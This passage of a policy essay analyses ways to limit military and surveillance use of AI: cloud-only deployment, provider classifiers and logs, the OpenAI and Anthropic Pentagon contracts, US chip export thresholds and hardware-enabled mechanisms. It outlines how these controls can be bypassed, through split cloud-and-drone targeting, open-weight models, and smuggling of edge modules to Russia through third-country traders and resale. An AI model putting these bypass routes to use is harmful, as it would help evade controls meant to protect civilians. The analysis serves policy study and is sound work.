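A limit on camera chips could restrict detection, template making and plate reading when these run in the camera. But it would have to bar almost every modern processor from cameras, and an operator could send stills to a server instead, as Flock does. The limit would therefore mostly raise network costs, and it would matter most in places with poor connections.

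Hardware could be more useful for checking that a camera deletes what it should. Attestation could prove that a police camera runs software that discards non-matches. It would help only where the police agree to it or a law requires it, and it couldn't detect a second camera placed beside the first.

Storing, joining and searching records requires no AI chips. The text records from a month of American license plate scans, at 500 bytes each, would take up about 10 terabytes, less than many hard drives hold. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI has no distinctive hardware that governments could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing, and that controls should focus on data. Their argument is convincing for databases, where the useful limits are on what operators collect, how long they keep it and who can search it.

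The argument is weaker for language models that repeatedly read a whole country's messages, because tens of thousands of powerful chips are harder to buy unnoticed than a few dozen. A chip restriction might slow that kind of surveillance or force a government to watch fewer people, but it wouldn't protect a small group the government had already chosen to watch.

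## Keeping the model in the cloud

Under cloud-only deployment, customers send requests to a model on a server and never receive its weights, so they can't install it in a drone or a camera. Whoever runs the server can also see what they ask for. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply the US military on a cloud-only basis, and argued that this would keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons.

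### What a provider can do from its own servers

Besides keeping logs, a provider can use one classifier to score each request before the model answers and another to score the answer before the customer sees it. If either score is too high, the system can block the exchange or send it to an employee to read.

Logs help most when no single request looks wrong. Asking when an office opens is harmless, but a user who asks for the working hours, cars and home addresses of forty officials may be drawing up a target list. The provider can notice this only if it keeps the requests and compares them.

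When someone finds a way around a filter, the provider can fix the filter for every customer at once. As a last resort, it can close a customer's account. The effect on the customer depends on how quickly they can switch to another model.

### What it loses on a customer's servers

A provider loses most of these powers if the model runs on servers that the customer controls or has cut off from outside networks, even if those servers are called a cloud. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon through a partner's platform. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court, once the model was supporting military operations, the company had no access to it and couldn't run classifiers or other monitoring. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company couldn't enforce the policy or directly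 see what the military did with Claude.

Anthropic was defending itself against a charge that it might sabotage military systems, so it had reason to stress how little control it had, but other evidence fits its account. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

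The model still refuses what its developer trained it to refuse, but a powerful customer may want fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the clause. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the statement a few hours later.

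### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to loosen its restrictions, except those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept.

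Anthropic refused. On 27 February Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously kept for foreign companies, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. OpenAI announced its own deal that night.

The next day OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It listed three "red lines" that ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said it would deploy its models only in the cloud, run and update its own classifiers, and keep "full discretion" over its safety systems. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved.

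The contract wording is looser than the red lines. It allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. It originally ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, and tied that limit to existing legal authorities.

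After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language to their agreement on 2 March. It bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

The table compares how much control a provider keeps in four arrangements. The two middle rows rest on the companies' own descriptions.

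| Where the model runs | Monitoring by the provider | Changing the filters | Cutting off the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's ordinary servers | Yes | At any time | At any time |
| Pentagon systems, on OpenAI's terms | Through classifiers that OpenAI runs | At OpenAI's discretion | If the Pentagon breaks the contract |
| Pentagon systems, as Anthropic supplied them | None | None after deployment | By withholding later versions |
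| Customer's own machine, with open weights | None | None | Impossible |

Outsiders can't check how OpenAI's monitoring works on a classified network. The Intercept obtained a contract amendment dated 27 February with a section called "System Oversight", but the government had blacked out all of that section's text. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government hadn't yet released their contracts for classified networks, which may have one.

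### Weapons with and without a link

OpenAI argued that its contract couldn't lead to fully autonomous weapons because these "would require edge deployment". The argument is sound for a weapon that must work without a connection. A drone whose link has been jammed can't reach a model in a data centre, and the Russian self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator.

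Anthropic had considered a similar arrangement during its negotiations and rejected it, according to The Decoder. The Atlantic, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, described the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can pass data through mesh networks that reach cloud data centres, and an army will want to keep them connected to its best models for as long as it can. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability programme is moving computing closer to the fighting. A server in a vehicle near the front could count as "cloud" and stay connected to a drone when a data centre in Virginia would lose contact.

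The objection is stronger when the work is split between the cloud and the drone. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, so it can't wait for a distant server to correct its course just before impact. But it can wait a few seconds for a choice of which of several vehicles to attack. A cloud model could make that choice, and a small tracking program on the drone could steer it to the target. The attack could then happen without any human involvement, even though OpenAI's model stayed in the data centre.

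The Pentagon is interested in connected drones like these. Transformer reports that the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, and that Anthropic reportedly made a pitch. Anthropic's objection was that current models aren't reliable enough, and it had offered to help the Pentagon improve autonomous weapons.

Planning a strike doesn't need edge deployment either. An analyst can use a hosted model to search intelligence reports, rank possible targets and draft a list, hours before any aircraft takes off. The Jerusalem Post notes that the military uses its classified networks for mission planning and weapons targeting, and OpenAI agreed to supply these networks.

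The cloud rule therefore keeps OpenAI's hosted models out of one kind of weapon, which rarely needs them because a small object detector is enough.

### Whether a classifier can tell that a person approved a strike

OpenAI says its classifiers will help it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. But according to Transformer, a source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that the classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack, and wouldn't be allowed to block an action that the government considered legal.

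The first point is hard to answer because the classifier can check only what passes through the model. If a model recommends a target, an officer may study the evidence for an hour or approve the target without looking, and the model's traffic could be the same in both cases. The military could send OpenAI a signed record of each approval, though the published terms don't require it. That record would show that someone approved the target, but not whether they studied the evidence.

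The second point is in dispute, since OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety systems. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" about what the Pentagon does with the technology.

OpenAI also replies that it doesn't depend on classifiers alone. Its cleared staff may notice what the classifiers miss, and the contract and existing law still apply. Several imperfect safeguards can work well together if they fail for different reasons, but staff, like classifiers, may not see what happens after the model answers, so both could miss the same problems.

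The contract may also be a weak layer. OpenAI said it refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change in the law wouldn't loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this is wrong. American courts normally read a phrase such as "lawful purposes" to mean whatever is lawful when someone acts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), for example, savings banks had contracts that required them to follow all applicable statutes and regulations. The Supreme Court held that this meant following the law as it changed.

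OpenAI's best counterargument is that the contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023. Howard and Versweyveld think the sentence containing that citation merely describes the directive. Even if they are mistaken, the sentence would only preserve a duty to test such systems before use. They worked from the published extracts, so the full contract might contain stronger terms.

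### Surveillance from the cloud

Cloud-only deployment does nothing to stop mass surveillance, most of which already happens in data centres. OpenAI seems to accept this. It gives cloud-only deployment as one reason the Pentagon couldn't use its models in autonomous weapons, but not as a reason the Pentagon couldn't use them for mass surveillance. For that, it relies on its safety systems, its staff, the contract and the law.

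Anthropic was worried about the law. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon wanted permission to process commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the US foreign intelligence surveillance law, but wanted a binding promise that Claude would not be used on commercial data. The Pentagon refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, later said that Anthropic had wanted to stop the Pentagon from using any public database, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*.

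The wording that OpenAI obtained on 2 March covers commercial data, so it addresses much of Anthropic's concern. But it protects only Americans, and it prohibits only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. An agency that searched a large dataset for foreign agents could argue that any Americans in it were there by accident.

A provider that runs the servers has a better chance of noticing mass surveillance than of checking a strike, because reading everyone's messages creates so much traffic. The million people in the earlier example produce 5 billion tokens a day. At 10,000 tokens per request, that would be 500,000 requests a day, or 75 million in five months. Surveillance on that scale would be hard to miss even alongside the traffic on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which handled tens of millions of prompts from 1.3 million people in its first five months,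 according to the War Department.

The provider would still have to find out whose messages they were and whether the agency was allowed to read them. It would also have to be willing to confront a customer that can end its contract.

### What other companies agreed to

Google accepted looser terms in April 2026. Its contract says its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, PYMNTS reports. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it controls its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, Fortune (2026) reports.

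In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were among them. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on any single AI vendor. Having several suppliers weakens cloud-only deployment as a control, because if one supplier blocks a job, the customer can take it to another.

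### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the supply chain label in two courts because the Pentagon had applied it under two different laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one of the designations. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

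The Washington ruling treats a provider's influence over its model as a security risk. Anthropic had told the court that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges accepted that the company meant well but held that its motives were legally irrelevant.

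The Pentagon had also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. A provider that can't see its model's traffic may have no means of oversight except asking the contractor, and in this case the Pentagon used the question as part of its argument for excluding the company.

By the court's reasoning, OpenAI's arrangement looks at least as risky to the Pentagon as Anthropic's did. A company that can update classifiers while the military is using a model has more power to interrupt an operation than one that loses access to the model on delivery. OpenAI's acceptance of use for "all lawful purposes" probably protected it. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

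The Pentagon has a serious case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Soldiers could be in danger if a model stopped working in the middle of an operation, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But cloud-only deployment loses most of its value as a control if the provider gives up the power to refuse.

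### When the customer can download a model

Cloud-only deployment restricts only one company's models, so the customer can still run another company's. Reflection, one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, has an open-weight model called Beam that would fit on a single well-equipped server, where no outside provider would monitor its use.

OpenAI has published weights too. At 4 bits per weight, its gpt-oss-120b would fill less than half the memory of Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor. It would probably generate 20 to 30 tokens per second there, about half its speed on an Apple laptop, because Thor has half the laptop's memory bandwidth. The model handles only text, so it couldn't guide a drone by camera, but it could turn a transcribed spoken order into instructions for a group of drones. OpenAI's promise not to put its models on edge devices covers what it supplies under the contract, but doesn't prevent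 anyone from running a downloaded model on such a device.

Keeping a model in the cloud therefore withholds only the lead of several months that the best hosted models have over open ones. That lead may matter for long, difficult jobs such as planning a campaign from thousands of reports. It matters much less for reading intercepted messages, and a few dozen gaming cards could read those of a million people.

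The threat to cut off a customer also becomes weaker as substitutes improve. In March 2026 the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests that losing the model suddenly would have been disruptive. A customer that keeps a good open-weight model ready on its own servers could switch much faster.

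## Restricting the sale and export of edge hardware

Cloud-only deployment can't affect models that people have already downloaded, so governments may try to control the hardware that would run them. The United States has the most detailed rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require an export licence based on a chip's speed, destination, buyer or intended use. Nearly all edge modules fall below the speed thresholds, but selling them to Russia's military is already illegal because of the buyer and destination, so Russia has to evade the rules to get them.

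### Scoring a chip

The speed limits use a score called total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Datasheets already count that step as two operations, so the score is usually the advertised TOPS multiplied by the number of bits, with no further doubling.

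The seller has to use the highest speed the maker claims, without sparsity, at whichever bit length gives the highest score. If a chip contains several processors, the seller adds their scores. The AGX Orin's 275 TOPS, for example, is the combined speed of a graphics processor and two smaller AI accelerators.

Nvidia's headline speeds for four of these five products assume sparsity, so the table halves them. The RTX 4090's score comes from *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), which argues against controlling AI through hardware.

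| Product | Advertised speed (TOPS) | Without sparsity | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 67 | 33.5 | 8 | About 270 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 275 | 137.5 | 8 | 1,100 |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 2,070 | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 330 | 16 | About 5,285 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 1,676 | 4 | About 6,700 |

### The 4,800 line

Chips fast enough to need special licences belong to a class called 3A090. A chip sold for data centres can fall into this class with a total processing performance (TPP) as low as 1,600, depending on its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density.

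Even a gaming card needs a US export licence for some countries if its total processing performance is 4,800 or above, unless an exception applies. The NAC exception requires the seller to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the ACA exception doesn't, according to a press release on Publicnow (2024).

Both Orin products are too slow for 3A090 to cover them, but Thor is exempt only because Nvidia sells it for robots. A data-centre chip with Thor's score of 4,140 would need a performance density below 1.6 to fall outside 3A090, so its area would have to exceed 2,500 square millimetres. That is about three times the area of the largest single chip that factories can normally print.

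It isn't always clear which chips qualify for this exemption. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* notes that BIS's April 2024 corrections didn't explain what "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" means. A successor to Thor only 16% faster would also cross the performance threshold. Nvidia might then sell a slower version, as it did with the RTX 4090D for China.

The 4,800 threshold makes little sense for language models on devices. Thor has four times the memory of an RTX 5090 and can hold a much larger model, but only the RTX 5090 scores above 4,800. BIS does consider memory in a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), which covers chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. It will now review licences to export these chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The RTX 5090 is well below both limits,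 but the easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of the product's US sales.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule's summary mentions no change to the 4,800 threshold.

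### Finding the export class

A finished product has its own export class, which also reflects features such as encryption. NVIDIA has a page for looking up its products' classifications but doesn't guarantee them, and the exporter remains responsible for getting them right. In *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply to christopher.wallwork lists the older Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial as 5A992.c. This class covers mass-market products with encryption, which can go to most countries without a licence.

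The Orin modules and Thor should be in the same class if their encryption is similar, because their chips don't meet the 3A090 test. The RTX 5090 does meet it, so a card or computer containing one should have a class ending in ".z", which marks products with a controlled chip. An exporter should check the exact part number before relying on either inference.

### Rules about the buyer

A device's speed matters much less when it is exported to Russia. Since February 2022, the United States has required a licence to export anything on its main control list there, including low-level classes such as 5A992, and it refuses most applications. Separate rules cover military buyers and military uses. Sellers also need a licence if they know that a trader in another country will pass the goods to Russia.

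The table applies these rules to a $249 Orin Nano Super kit, assuming that its class is 5A992.c.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| School in Germany | No | The kit is slow enough, and nothing about the buyer is suspicious |
| Robotics firm in China | Usually not | A licence is needed if the firm is blacklisted or the use is military |
| Trader in Kazakhstan | Usually not | A licence is needed if the seller knows the kit will go to Russia |
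| Drone factory in Russia | Yes | The destination, the buyer and the use all require one |

Traders are the weak point in controls on edge hardware. BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to many countries in Central Asia and the Middle East, but these rules don't cover an Orin module. A smuggler of data-centre chips would therefore have to deceive the seller or BIS earlier than a smuggler of drone parts, who can start with a lawful purchase.

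### How modules reach Russia

A Jetson module needs a carrier board to connect it to power, cameras and a network. Nvidia sells modules to distributors, and other companies build them into finished computers, such as the Chinese-made Leetop unit in the V2U drone. Someone buying such a computer doesn't have to deal with Nvidia or its distributors, and the customs form may describe it only as an industrial computer.

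American export rules can still apply to a module inside a foreign computer, but a small trading company in a third country may have no American business to lose by breaking them. It can also close and reopen under another name.

Resale is another route, since robotics firms and laboratories sell equipment they no longer need and a buyer can collect small lots from many sellers. Published accounts of Russian wreckage usually identify the module but not everyone who owned it, so the share that arrives by each route is unknown.

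Gupta and colleagues cite a Reuters investigation of Chinese sellers who got restricted Nvidia chips by buying surplus stock or using companies abroad. Those larger chips cost thousands of dollars each and draw a lot of attention. A module that costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a pocket should be easier to smuggle.

### What a higher price would do

If enforcement made smuggling so difficult that Russia had to pay four times the ordinary price, the $249 kit would cost $996, an increase of $747. A Shahed-type long-range drone costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, so the increase would add about 1.5% to 4% to its cost. The percentage would be even smaller for a cruise missile.

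The module's price matters more for small drones. Suppose a piloted drone costs $500 without the module. At the ordinary price, the module raises the cost to $749, so on-board guidance saves money per hit only if it makes the drone at least 1.5 times as likely to hit. At four times that price, the drone costs $1,496 and guidance has to triple the hit rate. For a $35,000 drone, the same price rise increases the required improvement in hit rate from 0.7% to 2.8%.

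Tripling the hit rate isn't necessarily difficult. If jamming leaves piloted drones with a 20% chance of hitting, guidance only has to raise that to 60%. Higher prices could therefore discourage the use of small self-guided drones on parts of the front with little jamming, but probably not where jamming is heavy.

### Shortages and substitutes

A shortage could restrict an army more than a price rise, because money doesn't help a buyer who can't find enough modules. An army that fits one module to each of 5,000 drones a month needs 60,000 a year. If suppliers worldwide sold a million suitable modules a year, the army would run short only if enforcement kept the share reaching it below 6%.

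The army could also buy the hardware before restrictions took effect. At $249 each, a year's supply would cost about $15 million. When companies asked for more time to prepare for the first advanced chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

Chinese chips are the bigger obstacle to creating a shortage. Rockchip rates the AI processor in its RK3588, a common chip on hobbyist boards, at 6 TOPS, and Huawei rates its Atlas 200 module at 22 TOPS. The small object detector described earlier needs about 0.27 TOPS at 30 frames per second, so either is more than fast enough to run it.

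Switching would still take work, because engineers would have to convert their models from Nvidia's software, reconnect the cameras and repeat the flight tests. Russia's continued use of Jetsons suggests that it finds them better or more convenient than the Chinese alternatives. A sudden shortage might therefore delay Russian drone production for weeks or months, but a delay of years seems unlikely.

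The United States has some influence over Chinese-designed chips made in factories outside China. Under the January 2025 rule, a factory must presume that a chip made with a fairly modern process belongs in 3A090 unless it has approved evidence to the contrary. This evidence can include the factory's own statement that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's Orin has 17 billion, so a Chinese equivalent could have qualified for such a statement. The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers in restricted countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This may make it harder for Chinese companies to have their best edge chips made abroad. But older processes are exempt from the presumption and are probably good enough for a chip that runs a small detector.

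### Lowering the threshold

BIS could lower the 4,800 line to cover edge modules. This table shows what different lines would include.

| Lowest TPP that needs a licence | Products it would add | Could an exempt chip still run a small detector? |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Jetson AGX Thor | Yes |
| 1,000 | Jetson AGX Orin | Yes |
| 250 | Orin Nano Super and many new laptops | Yes |
| 2 | Nearly every modern phone and smart camera | Only slowly |

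A licensing threshold of 250 would probably cover the Orin NX in the S-71M missile, since that module scores about 400 at its original advertised speed. But it would also cover ordinary laptops. Microsoft requires at least 40 TOPS from the AI processor in a "Copilot+" laptop, which at 8 bits is a score of 320, higher than the Orin Nano Super's. Russia could also switch to a 22-TOPS Huawei module, which scores about 176. Detection at 30 frames per second requires only 0.27 TOPS, a score of about 2.2 at 8 bits, so a threshold that stopped it altogether would have to be near 2.

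Licences apply only to certain destinations, so a student in Germany wouldn't notice the change. The burden would fall on buyers in the restricted countries and on companies that sell to them. When BIS asked for comments on its 2022 chip rules, one company warned that small firms would break them unknowingly or refuse lawful orders out of caution. A member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that Chinese products would replace American ones. BIS disagreed with a claim that only a few experts could understand the rules, but simplified them anyway. A threshold low enough to cover laptops would affect many more sellers.

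A chip's score can also change after the sale. Nvidia originally advertised the Orin Nano at 40 TOPS, which gives a score of 160. In December 2024 it released software that raised the same hardware to 67 TOPS and its score to about 270. With a threshold of 200, the update would have pushed kits that had already been exported over the limit.

In October 2022 the United States tried a low threshold with lighter restrictions. It created a class for chips of at least 8 TOPS that other classes didn't cover, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The class carried only anti-terrorism controls, so buyers in most countries could get the chips without a licence. A class like this makes products easier to identify and ban from particular places, but it doesn't reduce the general supply.

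### Puri's study of small models

The most detailed argument against lowering the threshold is a January 2026 study by Puri, of the US research organisation RAND. He found that a cap low enough to stop several kinds of online abuse would also block ordinary work. He reports a tenfold fall in the size of models averaging 35% on six tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. The highest average on his list was 52%, so his data provide little evidence about stronger models.

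To simulate past campaigns, he first measured how much computing small models use to produce text, images and speech. In one campaign, a network of 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit vote. Another was the 2015 fraud against the company Ubiquiti, which he represented as ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks. He also simulated producing 100,000 fake nude images in a month and making a scam call with a cloned voice that has to reply within seconds. Because many details were uncertain, he varied them and then widened the range of results tenfold in each direction.

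Puri says that each of his five lawful jobs needs more computing than any of these campaigns, but his figures don't support this for two of them. He puts a day of call-centre transcription at 10 to 100 trillion operations and a day of screening emails for phishing at 100 to 1,000 trillion. A 7-billion-weight model writing 65,000 tweets of 75 tokens each would need about 68,000 trillion. He also miscalculates the email figure, multiplying 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens to get 800,000 instead of 10 million. With that corrected, the email screening needs about 10,000 trillion operations, which is still less than the tweets.

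His warning about caps still holds for the tweets, because a cap limits a chip's speed and the campaign can run slowly. Spread over two weeks, the tweets need about 0.06 trillion operations per second. The corrected email filter needs about 0.35 trillion during an eight-hour day, and his example of object recognition in a self-driving car needs 0.64 trillion. A chip too slow for the tweets would be too slow for both. A cap also wouldn't stop an attacker from using several slower chips together, since BIS scores each chip separately.

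Puri didn't simulate weapons or surveillance, but he accepts that limits on computing would help against drone swarms and mass surveillance, where harm grows with the amount of hardware. This is a reasonable argument for limiting how many chips an operator can get, but a weaker one for limiting the speed of each chip, because one slow chip is enough for one drone.

### Blacklisting surveillance companies

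The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2023 that its chip rules were partly meant to limit "high-tech surveillance applications". Its main concern was the advanced chips used to train AI models. A camera can detect faces with a chip far slower than those the rules cover, so restrictions on surveillance equipment have to specify the buyer or the use.

In October 2019 the United States blacklisted several Chinese companies over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The list included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. American suppliers need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, even a cheap edge module. The blacklist doesn't stop these companies from selling their own products in other countries.

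The blacklist has had little visible effect on Hikvision's overall business. Its annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 89 billion in 2023. Revenue alone can't measure the effect, because sales might have grown faster without the blacklist and replacing American parts may have cost the company money. But the restriction didn't stop Hikvision from making cameras on a large scale.

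Gupta and colleagues note a Financial Times report that SenseTime and iFlytek had rented access to Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips through a cloud company, AI-Galaxy. Renting gave both companies another way to use American chips, without taking possession of them.

The November 2026 rule tries to limit this kind of rental. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides companies from China, or other countries under a US arms embargo, with more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 1,790 RTX 5090s. On the earlier estimate of 37 cards per million people, a company could rent enough to read the daily messages of about 48 million people and stay under the threshold. The 30-day rereading of a country of 60 million would take about 67,000 cards, far above the threshold. The rule might therefore restrict the most demanding surveillance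 by language model, provided the data centre reports its customers honestly, but it does not affect ordinary cameras.

### The EU's rule on surveillance exports

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 covers goods with both civilian and military uses. It includes a rule for cyber-surveillance products, which are specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information or telecommunication systems. Even if such a product isn't on the EU's control list, the exporter needs a licence once the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers this risk on its own must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

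This definition covers equipment for intercepting messages or breaking into phones but leaves out most edge hardware. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, cameras that film people in public places don't meet it, because they don't collect data from information or telecommunication systems. Face-recognition software that searches stored video may meet the definition if its maker specially designed it for covert surveillance. A general-purpose module almost certainly wouldn't meet the definition.

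Some evidence suggests that export rules can hurt a surveillance company based in Europe. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, which made software for spying on phones and computers, with selling it to Turkey without a licence. The company had already become insolvent after prosecutors moved to seize its assets. The case concerned an older rule on listed products, so it doesn't test the newer one. It also provides little evidence about whether Turkey or other customers found another supplier. The EU publishes figures on licence applications and refusals, but a buyer may still get the product elsewhere after a licence is refused.

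### The case against hardware limits

*Whack-a-Chip* is named for the way companies adapt each time the United States restricts a chip. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the US rules at the time.

Gupta and colleagues checked this against Tencent's published training code. The code used an Nvidia communications library, which ruled out AMD chips. It also used a number format that Nvidia's older chips can't handle, and a way of linking chips that Nvidia supports only on data-centre products. They couldn't tell from the code whether the chip was an H20, but the code was consistent with Tencent's account.

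Tencent made up for the weaker H20 chip with better software, using a mixture-of-experts model and dividing the training data and calculations among many chips. The H20 also had 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the usual version of the faster H100, and a limit on arithmetic speed did not remove that advantage.

The Tencent example is good evidence that a speed limit doesn't prevent a well-funded company from training a strong model. The limit may still have hindered Tencent, because Gupta and colleagues didn't measure how much longer the training took or how many more chips it needed. The example is also about training in data centres. Their argument is stronger for drones, since a weapon maker only has to run a small model, which an exempt chip can do without unusual software.

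Gupta and colleagues would rather have the government choose specific harmful uses and regularly test what models can do on limited hardware. BIS could try this before restricting modules by running drone-guidance software on boards below a proposed line and measuring how reliably they recognise vehicles from a moving aircraft. If these cheap boards did nearly as well as a Jetson, the new line would have little military value.

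### What export controls can still achieve

The best argument for controls on edge modules is that Russia still seems to want American ones. Stricter enforcement could force it to spend engineering time on replacements or accept less convenient parts. Even a few months' delay would matter during a war, especially if Ukraine used it to improve its air defences. This favours acting against a whole group of suppliers at once, before buyers can stockpile.

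The most promising rule would focus on large orders. Distributors could check who is behind an order for hundreds of modules, record the serial numbers and require resellers to do the same. A university buying three kits would face no extra work. A smuggler could split an order among several companies, but that would take more effort and leave more records.

Serial numbers would also help investigators after an attack. If several recovered modules came from the same distributor, its records would show who bought them, and BIS could blacklist that buyer or investigate its other orders. This would work less well for used modules, whose later owners may have kept no records. A distributor's records also can't show where a module is before it turns up in wreckage, which is one reason some people have proposed that chips report their location.

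## Building limits into the chip

A distributor's records end with the last sale it knows about. If a chip could prove where it is, or needed permission to keep working, its maker or a government would have some control after that sale. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed many such features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, but they designed nearly all of them for data-centre chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, stay online, and sit in buildings that an inspector can visit. A $249 edge module may never go online or be anywhere an inspector could find it.

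### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) has the fullest list, with 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), needing research and development, or speculative. Some get two ratings because a simple version is closer to deployment than a secure one.

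The mechanisms that can be deployed now, such as cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, building inspections and export controls, don't require any change to the chip. Counting operations on the chip, hardware off-switches and tamper-proof enclosures still need research and development. Location checks are closer to deployment because a software version should be feasible soon.

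Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the more ambitious mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have the mechanisms sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Edge hardware could take longer to replace. Data centres replace old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but a drone maker has less reason to upgrade. Nvidia's older modules run far faster than the small object detector described earlier needs, so modules sold before any new rule would stay useful in weapons for as long as they worked.

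### Location from reply time

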